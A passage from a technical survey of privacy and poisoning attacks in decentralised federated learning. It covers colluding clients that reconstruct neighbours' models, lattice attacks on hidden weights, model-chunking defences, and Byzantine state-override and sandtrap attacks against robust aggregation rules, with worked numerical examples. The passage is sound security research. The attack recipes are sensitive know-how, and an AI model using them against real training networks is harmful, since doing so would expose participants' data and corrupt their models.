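A client that works alone and always has the same neighbours, at least two of them, can never isolate one neighbour's model, no matter how many rounds it watches. Each sum it receives counts every neighbour exactly once, so any combination of sums gives all neighbours the same total weight and can't cancel all but one. The client can still learn how a neighbour's model changes. If only neighbour 1 updates between two sums, and the sum goes from 9 to 11, then neighbour 1's model rose by 2. Dekker and colleagues don't count this as a reconstruction and leave protection against it to later work.

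In experiments with random arrangements of three colluders and 15 honest neighbours, the colluders could work out at least one honest client's value in 11.0% of the arrangements. In those arrangements, this took 8.8 rounds on average, while training usually runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The result doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it assumes that the colluders are close together. Three colluders scattered at random over a large sparse network would seldom share enough neighbours to do this.

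A changing graph makes this leak worse, because a client that sums over several different sets of neighbours learns as much as several colluders with one set each. Reshuffling the graph made membership inference somewhat harder, but it also lets a single client collect overlapping sums without colluding.

Dekker and colleagues propose choosing a graph without short cycles. They prove that *k* colluders can't reconstruct anyone's value exactly if the shortest cycle in the graph, its *girth*, is longer than 2*k*. Without short cycles, each additional sum brings in too many new unknowns. The differencing example has a cycle of four links, P–X–Q–Y. The example with three sums has a cycle of six links, which runs from the first colluder through client 1, the second colluder, client 3, the third colluder and client 2 back to the first colluder.

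The theorem does not cover colluders with exactly one honest neighbour, and on some graphs they are the main danger. A ring of 50 clients has a girth of 50, so the theorem covers up to 24 colluders, but two adjacent colluders can still expose a client's model because each has only one honest neighbour. A torus has a girth of at most four, so the theorem gives no guarantee even against two colluders.

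Long cycles also require few links or a very large network. If every client has six neighbours, a graph that withstands three colluders needs at least 187 clients, and with ten neighbours it needs at least 911. Dekker and colleagues simulated 50 clients on random graphs and removed links until the shortest cycle reached a target length. Averaging then took considerably more rounds, and they recommend the method only where communication efficiency doesn't matter. Under the same exclusion, removing every cycle would protect against any number of colluders, but the clients at the ends of the graph would have just one neighbour.

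### Averages with hidden weights

All these attacks rely on the colluders knowing the weight of each client's model in each average. In many systems the weights differ from link to link, and secure aggregation can hide them too. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu and colleagues, November 2026) shows that hiding the weights doesn't necessarily stop colluders.

In their setting, the colluders follow the protocol and share everything they receive. Let $X_h$ hold the honest clients' updates, with one row per client and one column per parameter, and $X_c$ the colluders' updates. $W_{ch}$ holds the weights that colluders give honest clients, and $W_{cc}$ those they give themselves and each other. Then

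$$W_{ch}\,X_h = X_c^{\text{new}} - W_{cc}\,X_c$$

where $X_c^{\text{new}}$ holds the colluders' models after averaging. The colluders know everything on the right and nothing on the left. The problem is solvable because the same few weights apply to every parameter in the model, and because weights are simple fractions. Multiplying them by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers.

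In a small example, P, Q and R collude against the honest clients U and V. The weights are in tenths, and the colluders have already subtracted their own contributions and multiplied by ten.

| Colluder | Hidden weight of U | Hidden weight of V | Parameter 1 (U = 4, V = 7) | Parameter 2 (U = 10, V = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 15 | 23 |

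The colluders see only the last two columns. They notice that three times P's number equals Q's plus R's for parameter 1 (33 = 18 + 15), parameter 2 (39 = 16 + 23) and every other parameter. Each hidden column of weights must satisfy the same rule. If no weight is larger than 2, the only columns that do, apart from all zeros, are the correct ones, (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Q minus P then gives one client's parameters, 7 and 3, and subtracting those from P's numbers gives the other's, 4 and 10. The colluders now have both models but may not know which belongs to which client.

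With more clients, nobody could find such rules by eye. Cryptographers call the version with weights of 0 and 1 the *hidden subset sum problem*, and Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern published an attack on it in 1999. The attack uses *lattices*, which are the sets of points one can reach by adding whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. Lattice reduction algorithms search for the shortest vectors in such a set. The attack first looks for short combinations of the observed numbers that cancel for every parameter, like the rule in the example. It then searches for short vectors that satisfy all these rules, which should include the true weights because they are small.

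Yu and colleagues extend the attack to unequal weights and reduce the size of the problem before running it. They ignore colluders with no honest neighbours and directly solve the cases where a colluder has only one. The remaining clients usually fall into separate groups, most with no more than ten members even when the network has 200. They then run the lattice attack on each group separately.

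### Sorting the true weights from the false ones

The experiments used 100 trials per setting on random graphs in which clients had four neighbours on average, and included only groups that might be solvable. An attack counted as successful if its candidates included all the true weight columns.

| Clients | Share colluding | Success rate | Average number of candidate columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
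| 10 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

These rates overstate what the colluders learn, because the colluders still have to pick the right columns from the pool. The pool also contains false columns, because other sets of small numbers meet the same conditions. If weights up to 3 were possible in the example, the columns (1, 0, 3) and (1, 3, 0) would also fit.

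The colluders can discard many combinations because each client's weights add up to 1. They know how much weight they give themselves and each other, so they know how much is left for the honest clients. In the example, P has 0.2 left, and Q and R each have 0.3. Both the true and the false pair of columns add up to these amounts. But the false pair gives U or V a weight of zero in Q's average, so the colluders can rule it out if Q knows that both are its neighbours.

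In the experiments, far fewer combinations remained when the colluders knew more about the graph. When 60% of the ten clients colluded, nine of the first ten trials succeeded. In each of these nine, between 1 and 100 combinations remained if the colluders knew exactly who their neighbours were, between 4 and 750 if they knew only how many neighbours they had, and between 22,000 and 11.6 million if they knew neither. With 70% colluding and known neighbours, only one combination remained in seven of nine successful trials. Colluders usually know their neighbours, because pairwise masking requires clients to agree on keys with identified partners.

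False solutions can also leak data. In the example, the false pair gives 5 and 6 for parameter 1 instead of 4 and 7, because each false model mixes two thirds of one true model with one third of the other. Yu and colleagues ran gradient inversion on candidate solutions for CIFAR-10 photographs, and several false ones produced images that closely resembled the originals. In a test with tweets and logistic regression, one false solution recovered the numerical representations of two of the four tweets exactly. For the true solution, the recovered gradients produced images about as good as those from the real gradients, for batches of one to eight images.

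Equal weights make the attack easier. In trials with 40 clients, the true weights were among the candidates 97% of the time when 80% of clients colluded, and 44% of the time when 60% did. If the weights are equal and the colluders also know who their neighbours are, they already know the weights and can solve the equations directly. CESAR takes a plain average of models from identified senders, so colluders wouldn't need lattices to attack it.

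### Noise and rounding

Adding noise before secure aggregation doesn't prevent the colluders from separating the models. If a client sends the same noisy update to everyone, the equations still hold exactly, and the attack recovers the noisy update. This is a problem for distributed differential privacy. If five clients share the noise equally, each adds about 45% of what it would need on its own, and only that noise protects it once the colluders have separated the models.

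Adding noise to the average itself disrupts the attack. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the original attack then found none of the true weight columns, and a version designed to tolerate errors found 25% to 50% of them, too few to recover the models. Clients could get a similar effect without a trusted server by adding fresh noise to the copy they send each neighbour, as in Zip-DL. The colluders' equations would then no longer involve the same numbers.

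Rounding the average to four decimal places also defeated the error-tolerant attack. With eight places, the attack succeeded on all three datasets when it used at least four parameters. Rounding each model before masking it, as CESAR does to six places, gives no such protection, because the masked sums of the rounded models are exact.

### How much collusion the attacks need

The lattice attack needs at least as many colluders as honest clients in the group it targets, and the averages the colluders receive must give independent equations. On a complete graph with equal weights, every colluder receives the same average, so even 99 colluders have only one equation. If there are two or more honest clients, the colluders learn only the sum of those clients' updates.

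The attack recovers exact training steps only in the first round, when all clients start from the same parameters. In later rounds it recovers each client's model after local training, but the colluders can't compute the gradient without the model the client started from. They can still use the recovered models to test whether particular records were in a client's training data.

The tests assumed that 60% to 80% of clients collude, which is hard to imagine in a closed group of ten hospitals, where at least six would have to conspire. In random undirected graphs, the share of honest clients beyond the colluders' reach stayed high until 40% to 60% of the network was corrupt, then fell sharply. For closed groups, the more realistic risk is that a few colluders happen to surround an honest client, and giving every client five or six neighbours makes this very unlikely.

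In an open network, however, the attacker needs a majority only around its victim. It can register two clients and link one to the victim and both to each other. The client linked to the victim then has a single honest neighbour, so its average reveals the victim's update in every round. If clients require at least *s* masks, the attacker needs *s* + 1 identities instead of two. Creating each additional identity takes almost no effort unless someone checks who is behind it, and Biswas and colleagues restrict CESAR to networks that verify their members' identities.

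## Does sending a model in pieces protect its owner?

Splitting a model into pieces protects its owner against a single curious client, as long as that client can't tell which pieces belong together. If it can, or if many clients pool the pieces they receive, the protection shrinks towards that of sending the whole model.

### Which parameters a client sends

The usual form of sparsification, called Top-K, sends only the parameters that changed most in training. It seems to improve privacy as well as save bandwidth, since neighbours see less of the model.

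Biswas and colleagues tested this by repeating their first-round reconstruction of ImageNet photographs with partial models. They compared the reconstructions with the originals using LPIPS, a score between 0 and 1 that rises as two images look less alike.

| What each client sent | Average LPIPS score | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 0.266 | close to the originals |
| The eighth of parameters with the largest changes | 0.346 | still recognisable |
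| A random eighth | 0.781 | blurred beyond recognition |

The attack works from the gradient, and a few large values account for most of a gradient's squared length. Suppose training changes eight parameters by 8, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The largest change accounts for 64/71, or 90%, of the squared length, while a randomly chosen one accounts for 12.5% on average. Top-K saves bandwidth by sending only the largest changes, which are the ones an attacker needs most.

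Random selection hides more but slows learning. When clients training on CIFAR-10 sent a random eighth of their models each round, accuracy was 16.9 percentage points lower than when they sent full models. Biswas and colleagues propose Shatter, which aims to send out the whole model while showing each recipient only a random piece.

### How Shatter works

Each client runs *k* virtual nodes, which are small processes on remote machines that exchange messages on its behalf. One round has five steps:

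1. The client trains its model on its own data.
2. It divides the parameters into *k* equal chunks. All clients use the same random division, which stays fixed throughout training, and each virtual node always handles the same chunk.
3. A coordinator that doesn't know who runs which virtual node links all the virtual nodes in a new random graph, in which each has *r* neighbours.
4. Each virtual node sends its chunk to its *r* neighbours and passes the chunks it receives to its owner.
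5. The owner averages each parameter over its own value and all the values it received.

Suppose client B's model has four parameters, one per chunk, and each of B's four virtual nodes has two neighbours. B then receives eight chunks, but not necessarily two for each parameter.

| Chunk | B's value | Values B receives | B's next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13, 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 24, 18, 22 | 21 |
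| 3 | 5 | 3, 8, 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | none | 7 |

B also sends each of its own values to two recipients, so its whole model goes out twice, as it would with two neighbours in D-PSGD. A client that receives B's 20 learns only that some virtual node holds 20 for chunk 2. It can't tell that the 10 it received for chunk 1 came from the same client.

Biswas and colleagues rejected three other ways of dividing the model. If clients cut it into consecutive slices, the slice with the last layer reveals much more than the others. If chunks overlap, a recipient can match two chunks from the same client by the value they share. If virtual nodes switch chunks over time, an attacker can follow a single node late in training, when parameters barely change, and collect the whole model.

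They also prove that training converges. The largest error term after *T* rounds is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{L F_0\,\sigma^2}{nHT}}$$

where *n* is the number of clients, *H* the number of local steps per round, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradients, *L* the smoothness of the loss and $F_0$ the initial distance from the lowest loss. No method of this kind can improve on this term. The number of neighbours per virtual node can stay constant as the network grows.

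However, the proof covers a simpler averaging rule than the one clients use. The simpler rule adds up the values received for each parameter, divides by *r* and ignores the client's own value. Under that rule, B's second parameter would become 32 and its fourth would become 0. The evidence that Shatter's actual rule trains well therefore comes from the experiments.

### What one attacker receives

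A given virtual node of the victim has a link to a given virtual node of the attacker with probability $r/(nk-1)$. Treating links as independent, the chance that a particular chunk reaches the attacker in one round is

$$q = 1-\Big(1-\frac{r}{nk-1}\Big)^{k}$$

and the chance that all *k* chunks do is $q^k$. With 100 clients and eight neighbours per virtual node, the results are:

| Virtual nodes per client | Average share of the victim's model received | Chance of receiving all of it |
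|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 7.8% | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 16 | 7.7% | about 2 in a billion billion |

Adding virtual nodes hardly changes how much of the victim's model reaches the attacker on average. But with 16 virtual nodes, the attacker typically gets one or two chunks instead of occasionally getting the whole model.

Biswas and colleagues support this with an argument from information theory. Assuming that model parameters follow a normal distribution, they bound the mutual information between the parameters an attacker receives and those it doesn't. If the attacker receives *d* parameters, the bound grows with

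$$\hat B^{\,d}\,d^{\,d/2}$$

where $\hat B$ depends on how strongly the parameters vary together. Since *d* falls on average as clients add virtual nodes, they conclude that privacy improves.

This argument is weak. In the example, the average falls only from 8.1% to 7.7%. One chunk of the paper's image classifier has about 700,000 parameters, and the bound for a chunk that size is too large to rule anything out. This mutual information also measures how well the attacker could predict the missing parameters, not what the received ones reveal about the data. It is zero for an attacker who has the whole model, because no parameters are missing. The case for Shatter therefore depends on how it performs against actual attacks.

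### Results with 16 virtual nodes

Besides membership inference and gradient inversion, Biswas and colleagues ran a linkability attack to find out whose model each chunk came from. The attacker has every candidate's training data. It fills in the missing parameters, measures the resulting model's loss on each candidate's data, and picks the candidate with the lowest loss.

In the main test, 100 clients trained on the same CIFAR-10 task on which Muffliato had failed to give both a useful model and much protection. In the baseline, clients again sent whole models.

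| | Whole models | 2 virtual nodes | 16 virtual nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 51.7% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Membership inference, median AUC | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

With 16 virtual nodes, the median success rate of the linkability attack fell from 36.5% to 2.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. In the separate ImageNet test, the LPIPS score was 3.1 times as high as with whole models, and the researchers couldn't make out anything meaningful in the reconstructions. Accuracy rose because the chunks of one model reach more clients, which mixes the models better.

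The gains were smaller where models leaked less to begin with. On a language model fine-tuned on tweets, using eight virtual nodes lowered the membership test's AUC by only 0.03 to 0.04, from at most 0.56.

The membership and linkability attackers filled in the missing parameters from the previous round's average model. With 16 chunks, this meant that 15/16 of the model they tested wasn't the victim's. An attack designed for partial models might do better.

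Shatter also requires more communication than D-PSGD. The chunks travel from owner to virtual node, between virtual nodes, and back to an owner, so clients send $2+1/r$ times as much data, where $r$ is the number of neighbours per virtual node. With six neighbours, that is about 2.2 times. With 16 virtual nodes per client, the number of messages also rises to about 35 times that of D-PSGD, although most are small.

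### What fails when clients can link chunks

Biswas and colleagues assume that the network is closed, that its members are verified and don't collude, that nobody alters models maliciously, and that nobody can find out who runs a virtual node.

The last assumption matters most, because an attacker collects more chunks every round. In the example with 100 clients and 16 virtual nodes each, a single attacker has a 99.5% chance of receiving all of a victim's chunks at least once within 100 rounds. Late in training, chunks from different rounds can be combined into something close to the victim's current model. The attacker's only obstacle is that it doesn't know which chunks are the victim's.

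Virtual nodes keep their identifiers and their chunks throughout training, so an attacker that identifies a victim's virtual nodes once can keep collecting from them. The linkability tests assessed each chunk separately, but an attacker could combine the evidence on one virtual node over many rounds. A company that hosted the virtual nodes might not need an attack, since it could see which client pays for which processes.

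Clients that collude can collect a victim's chunks in fewer rounds. Ten colluders out of 100 would together receive about 55% of the chunks each round, and 30 would receive about 91%. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that collusion has the same effect as larger chunks, and that if all other clients collude, Shatter protects no better than sending whole models. One person posing as many clients would have the same advantage.

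Betmezoğlu's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (2025), tested splitting without virtual nodes. Each client sent a different chunk of its model to each neighbour, and the neighbours knew who had sent it. In the membership test, 16 clients, each with three neighbours, trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, making full passes over their data.

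| Chunks sent to each neighbour | Membership inference, AUC | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 0.90 | 52.6% |
| Always the same chunk | 0.96 | 37.9% |
| A random chunk each round | 0.95 | 38.3% |
| Each chunk in turn | 0.89 | 51.6% |

Sending fixed or random chunks made the attack slightly more successful. Each parameter reached only one neighbour per round, so clients averaged less and their models stayed closer to their own data. Shatter avoids this by sending every chunk to several recipients. The test appears to have used the clients' complete models, which a neighbour with one chunk doesn't have. If so, it measures how much the models memorise and overstates what a chunk reveals.

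Betmezoğlu also strengthened the linkability attack by matching all chunks to neighbours at once, one to each neighbour, to minimise the total loss. Suppose chunk X has a loss of 1.0 on A's data and 1.2 on B's, while chunk Y has a loss of 0.5 on A's and 1.5 on B's. Matching each chunk separately assigns both to A. The joint method assigns Y to A and X to B, because the total loss of 1.7 is lower than the 2.5 for the reverse.

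The joint method did better in every experiment. Against whole models from clients that made full passes over their data, it was almost always right. Sending fixed or random chunks usually lowered its success, but on CIFAR-10 with full passes it worked almost as well with a tenth of each neighbour's data as with all of it. An attacker could adapt joint matching to Shatter, because two virtual nodes that handle the same chunk must belong to different clients.

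### Newer ways of splitting models

Shatter's extra communication comes from its virtual nodes, not from splitting the model. In *Mosaic Learning*, Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2026) sent each piece of a model directly from client to client over its own random graph. Clients sent no more data than with whole models, and accuracy was up to 12 percentage points higher when their data differed strongly. Splitting made little difference when the data were similar. The researchers did not test privacy, and without virtual nodes a recipient can see who sent each piece.

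In *ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026), recipients know who sent an update, but each only ever sees part of it. Some clients act as aggregators, each responsible for one fixed piece of the model. Every client sends each aggregator the matching piece of its update. The aggregator averages that piece over all clients and returns the result, so everyone ends up with exactly the federated average. With 16 aggregators, each sees the same sixteenth of a client's update in every round and never receives the rest.

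Fenoglio and colleagues criticise Shatter for more than doubling communication and for averaging only within neighbourhoods. ERIS avoids both problems, but if all its aggregators collude, they can reassemble every client's update without having to work out which pieces belong together.

Other designs focus on hiding the sender. *Privacy-preserving Chunk Scheduling in a BitTorrent Implementation of Federated Learning* (Li, Dogani and colleagues, 2026) presents FLTorrent, in which clients share their updates in chunks, like files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network, until everyone has all of them. At the start of a round, a client has only its own chunks to offer, so its neighbours can easily guess whose they are. FLTorrent therefore begins each round with a warm-up in which a coordinator, called the tracker, makes clients collect and pass on other clients' chunks.

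In one example, 50 clients each split an update into 10 chunks, and the warm-up lasts until every client holds at least 50 chunks. At most 10 of these are the client's own, so a neighbour that receives a random chunk and assumes the sender owns it has about a 20% chance of being right. In simulations, attackers did little better than guessing among their neighbours, and the full set of protections made rounds 6–10% longer for large language models. The tracker knows who owns every chunk, so clients have to trust it.

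FLTorrent delivers complete updates, which recipients can test to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. They can also try to identify an update's owner from its contents, and such linkability attacks work far better on whole models than on small chunks. Li and colleagues leave defence against attacks on the contents to other protections, such as noise or secure aggregation.

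*UnlinkableDFL* (2026) hides senders without a trusted tracker. Clients send each piece separately through a mixnet, a network of relays that shuffles messages so that observers can't match senders to recipients. But clients cut the flattened model into fixed-size slices, a division similar to the one Biswas and colleagues rejected because the last layer reveals too much.

### Masking a sparse model

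Secure aggregation can hide the values that Top-K exposes. An early method, *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), needed a central server to collect the masked values and remove leftover masks when clients dropped out. CESAR needs no server, and Biswas and colleagues report that it exchanged 66.7% less data than D-PSGD sending full models and was as accurate as unmasked training with the same sparsification.

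But with Top-K, the lists of chosen parameters that CESAR's clients exchange depend on their data, so the lists can leak information even though the values stay hidden. Biswas and colleagues exclude this leak from their privacy guarantee.

*Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme where each client also uses a secret random permutation of the parameter positions. Colluding clients can learn neither the permutation nor the client's mask, provided their number stays within a chosen limit. During setup, clients must secretly share permutation matrices that cover the full model, so the amount of setup grows with the size of the model even if clients later send only a small part of it.

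## How do clients defend themselves against poisoned models?

Clients defend themselves with robust aggregation rules, which trim, clip or reject models that look unusual. These rules stop crude attacks, and some have withstood carefully designed ones in tests. Their guarantees are weak on sparse graphs, where each client receives few models and an attacker can choose which clients to surround.

### How one neighbour can take over a model

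Wu, Chen and Ling (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* that, under plain averaging, a poisoned model also harms clients that have no link to the attacker. A client that averages in the poisoned model trains on the result and sends it to its other neighbours.

In the state-override attack, which Pasquini and colleagues designed, the attacker decides exactly which model the victim will hold next. Suppose the victim averages *m* models with equal weights. One of them is the attacker's model *p*, and the others add up to *S*. The victim's next model is then $(S+p)/m$. If the attacker wants this to equal a target $x^*$, it solves for *p* and sends

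$$p = m\,x^* - S$$

Say the victim's own value is 1.0 and its honest neighbours send 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, so *S* is 4.2. To give the victim a model of −5, the attacker sends 5 × (−5) − 4.2 = −29.2. The victim computes (4.2 − 29.2)/5 = −5.

The attacker has to know *S*, so it needs links to all of the victim's neighbours and must send its own model last. If all clients have to send at the same time, the attacker can use the previous round's models. In Pasquini and colleagues' test of this version, the attacker still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model, and nearly all of it by the end of training. The attacker can override several victims in one round by sending each a different model.

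The attack also helps to reconstruct training data. Because the attacker knows the planted model, it can recover the victim's next gradient by subtraction. It can also choose parameters that make the gradient retain more detail about the training examples. Pasquini and colleagues used such parameters to reconstruct photographs from batches of 64, compared with 16 in their passive attack. The attack takes two rounds, one to plant the model and one to collect the gradient.

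Other attackers want to damage the model or plant a *backdoor*, which makes it misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen mark, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph.

### Trimmed mean, self-centred clipping and IOS

*Trimmed mean* treats each parameter separately. The client sorts the *m* values it holds for that parameter, drops the *q* smallest and the *q* largest, and averages the rest. With $x_{(k)}$ as the *k*-th smallest value, the result is

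$$\frac{1}{m-2q}\sum_{k=q+1}^{m-q}x_{(k)}$$

*Self-centred clipping* keeps every model but limits how far each one can pull. The client measures the difference between a neighbour's model and its own, and shortens it to a threshold $\tau$ if it is longer:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\Big(x_i^{t+1/2}+\mathrm{clip}\big(x_j^{t+1/2}-x_i^{t+1/2},\tau\big)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{clip}(z,\tau)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert}\Big)z$$

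*Iterative outlier scissor* (IOS), which Wu and colleagues propose, removes whole models one at a time. The client starts with a trusted set *U* that contains every model it holds and computes their weighted average:

$$x_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{\sum_{j\in U}W_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_{j\in U}W_{ij}}$$

The client discards the model farthest from this average, but never its own, and recomputes the average. It repeats this until it has discarded *q* models, then uses the latest average as its next model.

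Suppose the client again holds 1.0 and receives 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 from honest neighbours, but this time it also receives a poisoned value of 100. The average without the poisoned value is 1.05.

- The plain average is 104.2/5 = 20.84.
- Trimmed mean with one cut at each end drops 0.9 and 100, and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to get 1.1.
- Clipping at 0.3 leaves the honest differences of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 alone and shortens the difference of 99 to 0.3. They add up to 0.5, and a fifth of that moves the client to 1.1.
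- IOS with one discard removes 100, which is farthest from 20.84, and gets 1.05.

A more cautious attacker sends 1.25. The first average is then 1.09, and the value farthest from it is 0.9, which is honest. IOS discards 0.9 and keeps the poisoned value, which gives about 1.14, so the smaller poisoned value does more harm under IOS than the extreme one. Trimmed mean still gives 1.1 and clipping gives 1.09. Noise added for privacy makes such attacks easier because it spreads out the honest models.

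### Why rules built for servers can fail on a graph

Some aggregation rules that work well for a federated server stop decentralised clients from ever agreeing, even when nobody attacks. For example, suppose six honest clients form a ring, with three neighbouring clients holding the value 0 and the other three holding 10. Each client takes the median of its own value and its two neighbours' values. Every client has at least one neighbour with the same value, so the median is always its own value and nothing changes. Repeated plain averaging would bring everyone to 5. On a ring, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is the same as the median, so it gets stuck too.

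Wu and colleagues identify a second problem, uneven influence. D-PSGD's weights are the same in both directions, so every client's data count equally in the long run. But a rule that keeps discarding the same honest client's models reduces that client's influence on the shared model. Wu and colleagues prove that disagreement and uneven influence both increase the final error. IOS limits uneven influence by starting from weights that are also the same in both directions.

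In tests on a random graph of ten honest and two Byzantine clients, with data that differed between clients, median-based rules did poorly, as did Krum, which picks the single model closest to its nearest fellow models. IOS had the highest accuracy, and its clients' models differed little.

A client using IOS needs an estimate of how many of its neighbours are Byzantine. To set its weights, it usually also needs to know how many links each neighbour has, and a Byzantine neighbour can lie about this. Wu and colleagues suggest running a separate protocol first to establish the graph reliably.

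Clipping depends on its threshold. A large one gives attackers more influence, while a small one slows agreement and can also increase data leakage. The theoretically ideal threshold is

$$\tau_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}W_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the total weight of the client's Byzantine neighbours. In the example it is about 0.24, close to the 0.3 used above. But a client that could compute it would already know who is honest, so in practice clients choose a fixed number.

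### BALANCE

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose BALANCE in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. With this rule, a client doesn't need to know how many of its neighbours are malicious. It compares each received model with its own and accepts the model only if

$$\lVert x_i^{t+1/2}-x_j^{t+1/2}\rVert \le \gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\lVert x_i^{t+1/2}\rVert$$

where *T* is the total number of rounds. The client averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own, giving its own a fixed share $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, $\kappa$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.5. At the start, an accepted model may therefore differ from the client's own by up to 30% of that model's length. By the end the limit is about 11%, because honest models should have moved closer together.

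In the example, the client first accepts 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, rejects 100, and ends up at about 1.03. With the final limit, it would also reject the honest 1.2. Clients reject honest neighbours if the limit tightens too quickly and accept attackers if it is too loose.

In the main experiments, 20 clients had ten neighbours each, and four clients were malicious. About 80% of each client's data came from one class. Each number in the table is the highest error among the honest clients on MNIST, so a rule does well only if it protects all of them.

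| Rule | No attack | Poisoned input features | Attack designed against trimmed mean | Attack adapted to BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 49% | 81% | 87% |
| Self-centred clipping | 10% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| UBAR | 14% | 90% | 14% | 14% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

UBAR first selects the models closest to the client's own, then keeps only those that make smaller errors on the client's data. Clients that trained alone had an error of 29%, so under several of these attacks, cooperating with a weak defence was worse than not cooperating.

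BALANCE also did well when each client's data came from only three classes, with errors of 10–14%. Krum's error in that setting was 46% even without an attack, because honest models trained on such different data look like outliers. BALANCE was the only rule that withstood 50% malicious clients, and it withstood the adapted attack with 80%. It can do this because each client compares the models it receives with its own, so it doesn't depend on most neighbours being honest.

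Fang and colleagues prove that the attackers can't slow a client's convergence, but the client may stop short of the best model by an amount that grows with $\gamma$. The proof assumes that clients have similar data, but the experiments do not. The error bound also doesn't shrink when a client has more honest neighbours, so the proof limits the damage attackers can do but doesn't show that cooperation helps. They tested nine attacks, but not state-override.

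### What attackers gain from a graph

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* that a Byzantine client on a graph gains a larger weight in its neighbours' averages, and can also concentrate on one victim and send different neighbours different models.

To test how much the attacker's weight matters, they ran an attack that pushes clients' models apart, with eight honest clients, one attacker and plain averaging. The models ended up farthest apart on a ring and closest together on a complete graph. To isolate the effect of sending different models to different clients, they used a complete graph, where the attacker's weight is the same as in federated learning. The decentralised attacker sent each client's own update back to it with a little noise, while the federated attacker could send only one noisy average to the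 server. The decentralised models lost more accuracy.

An attacker that concentrates on one victim can use the *sandtrap* attack, which is state-override with the victim's own current model as the target. The victim then learns nothing from anyone. In the example, the attacker sends 5 × 1.0 − 4.2 = 0.8, so the average is 1.0, the value the victim already had. An honest neighbour could easily have sent 0.8. Clipping at 0.3 leaves that value unchanged, and trimmed mean and BALANCE also return 1.0.

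Raynal and colleagues ran the state-override and sandtrap attacks against self-centred clipping, which they considered the strongest rule at the time. The attacker knew every message on the network. They tested a torus graph and a dumbbell graph, which is two groups joined by a bridge. The table shows accuracy on MNIST after 300 rounds with a fixed threshold.

| Graph | No attack | State-override | Sandtrap, victim | Sandtrap, other clients |
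|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

Clipping caps how far one model can move a client in a round, but it doesn't stop the attacker from pushing the same way every round. With five equal weights and a threshold of 0.3, each push moves the client by up to 0.06. Its neighbours would normally pull it back, but the attacker pushes them too. Within 150 rounds, every client's model had become the all-zero model the attacker had chosen. The ideal threshold made things worse, because the attacker's earlier pushes spread the models further apart, which raised the threshold.

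These tests cover nine clients, one dataset and an attacker with unrealistic knowledge, although a client linked to everyone would see nearly as much. Raynal and colleagues conclude that decentralised learning can never be more robust than federated learning, but they assume an honest server. A malicious server can replace every client's model in one round, without needing any particular links.

### How many Byzantine neighbours a rule can tolerate

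Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, worked out how much Byzantine influence any rule can withstand. They count a rule as robust if one exchange always brings the honest models closer, on average, to their mean.

The classic limit is that fewer than a third of the clients may be Byzantine, and an example with three clients shows why. Suppose A's model is 0, B's model is 10, and C is Byzantine. C sends 0 to A and 10 to B. A would receive the same messages if A and C were honest and agreed on 0 while B was lying, and in that case A should not move. So A stays at 0. By the same reasoning B stays at 10, and the honest models never get closer.

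On other graphs, the limit depends on two numbers. One is *b*, the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest client. If all links have a weight of 1, this is simply the number of Byzantine neighbours. The other is $\mu$, the algebraic connectivity of the graph that remains when only honest clients are counted. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no rule can be robust on every graph with given values of *b* and $\mu$ unless

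$$2b<\mu$$

They also propose a practical rule, CS₊, that is robust whenever $4b<\mu$. The table shows both conditions for 16 honest clients with link weights of 1.

| How the honest clients are linked | $\mu$ | Byzantine neighbours per client, limit for any rule | Limit for CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Torus | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

On the two sparse graphs, connectivity alone can't guarantee protection against even one Byzantine neighbour. The theorem shows only that each rule fails on some graph with the same two numbers, so some rules may still work on some toruses. A guarantee based on other properties of the graph might allow more attackers.

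Earlier guarantees were much weaker. The guarantee for IOS requires $8b\sqrt{h}\le\mu$, where *h* is the number of honest clients. On a complete graph with 100 honest clients, this condition allows one attacker, whereas the guarantee for CS₊ allows 24. The earlier guarantee for self-centred clipping relied on the ideal threshold, which clients can't compute.

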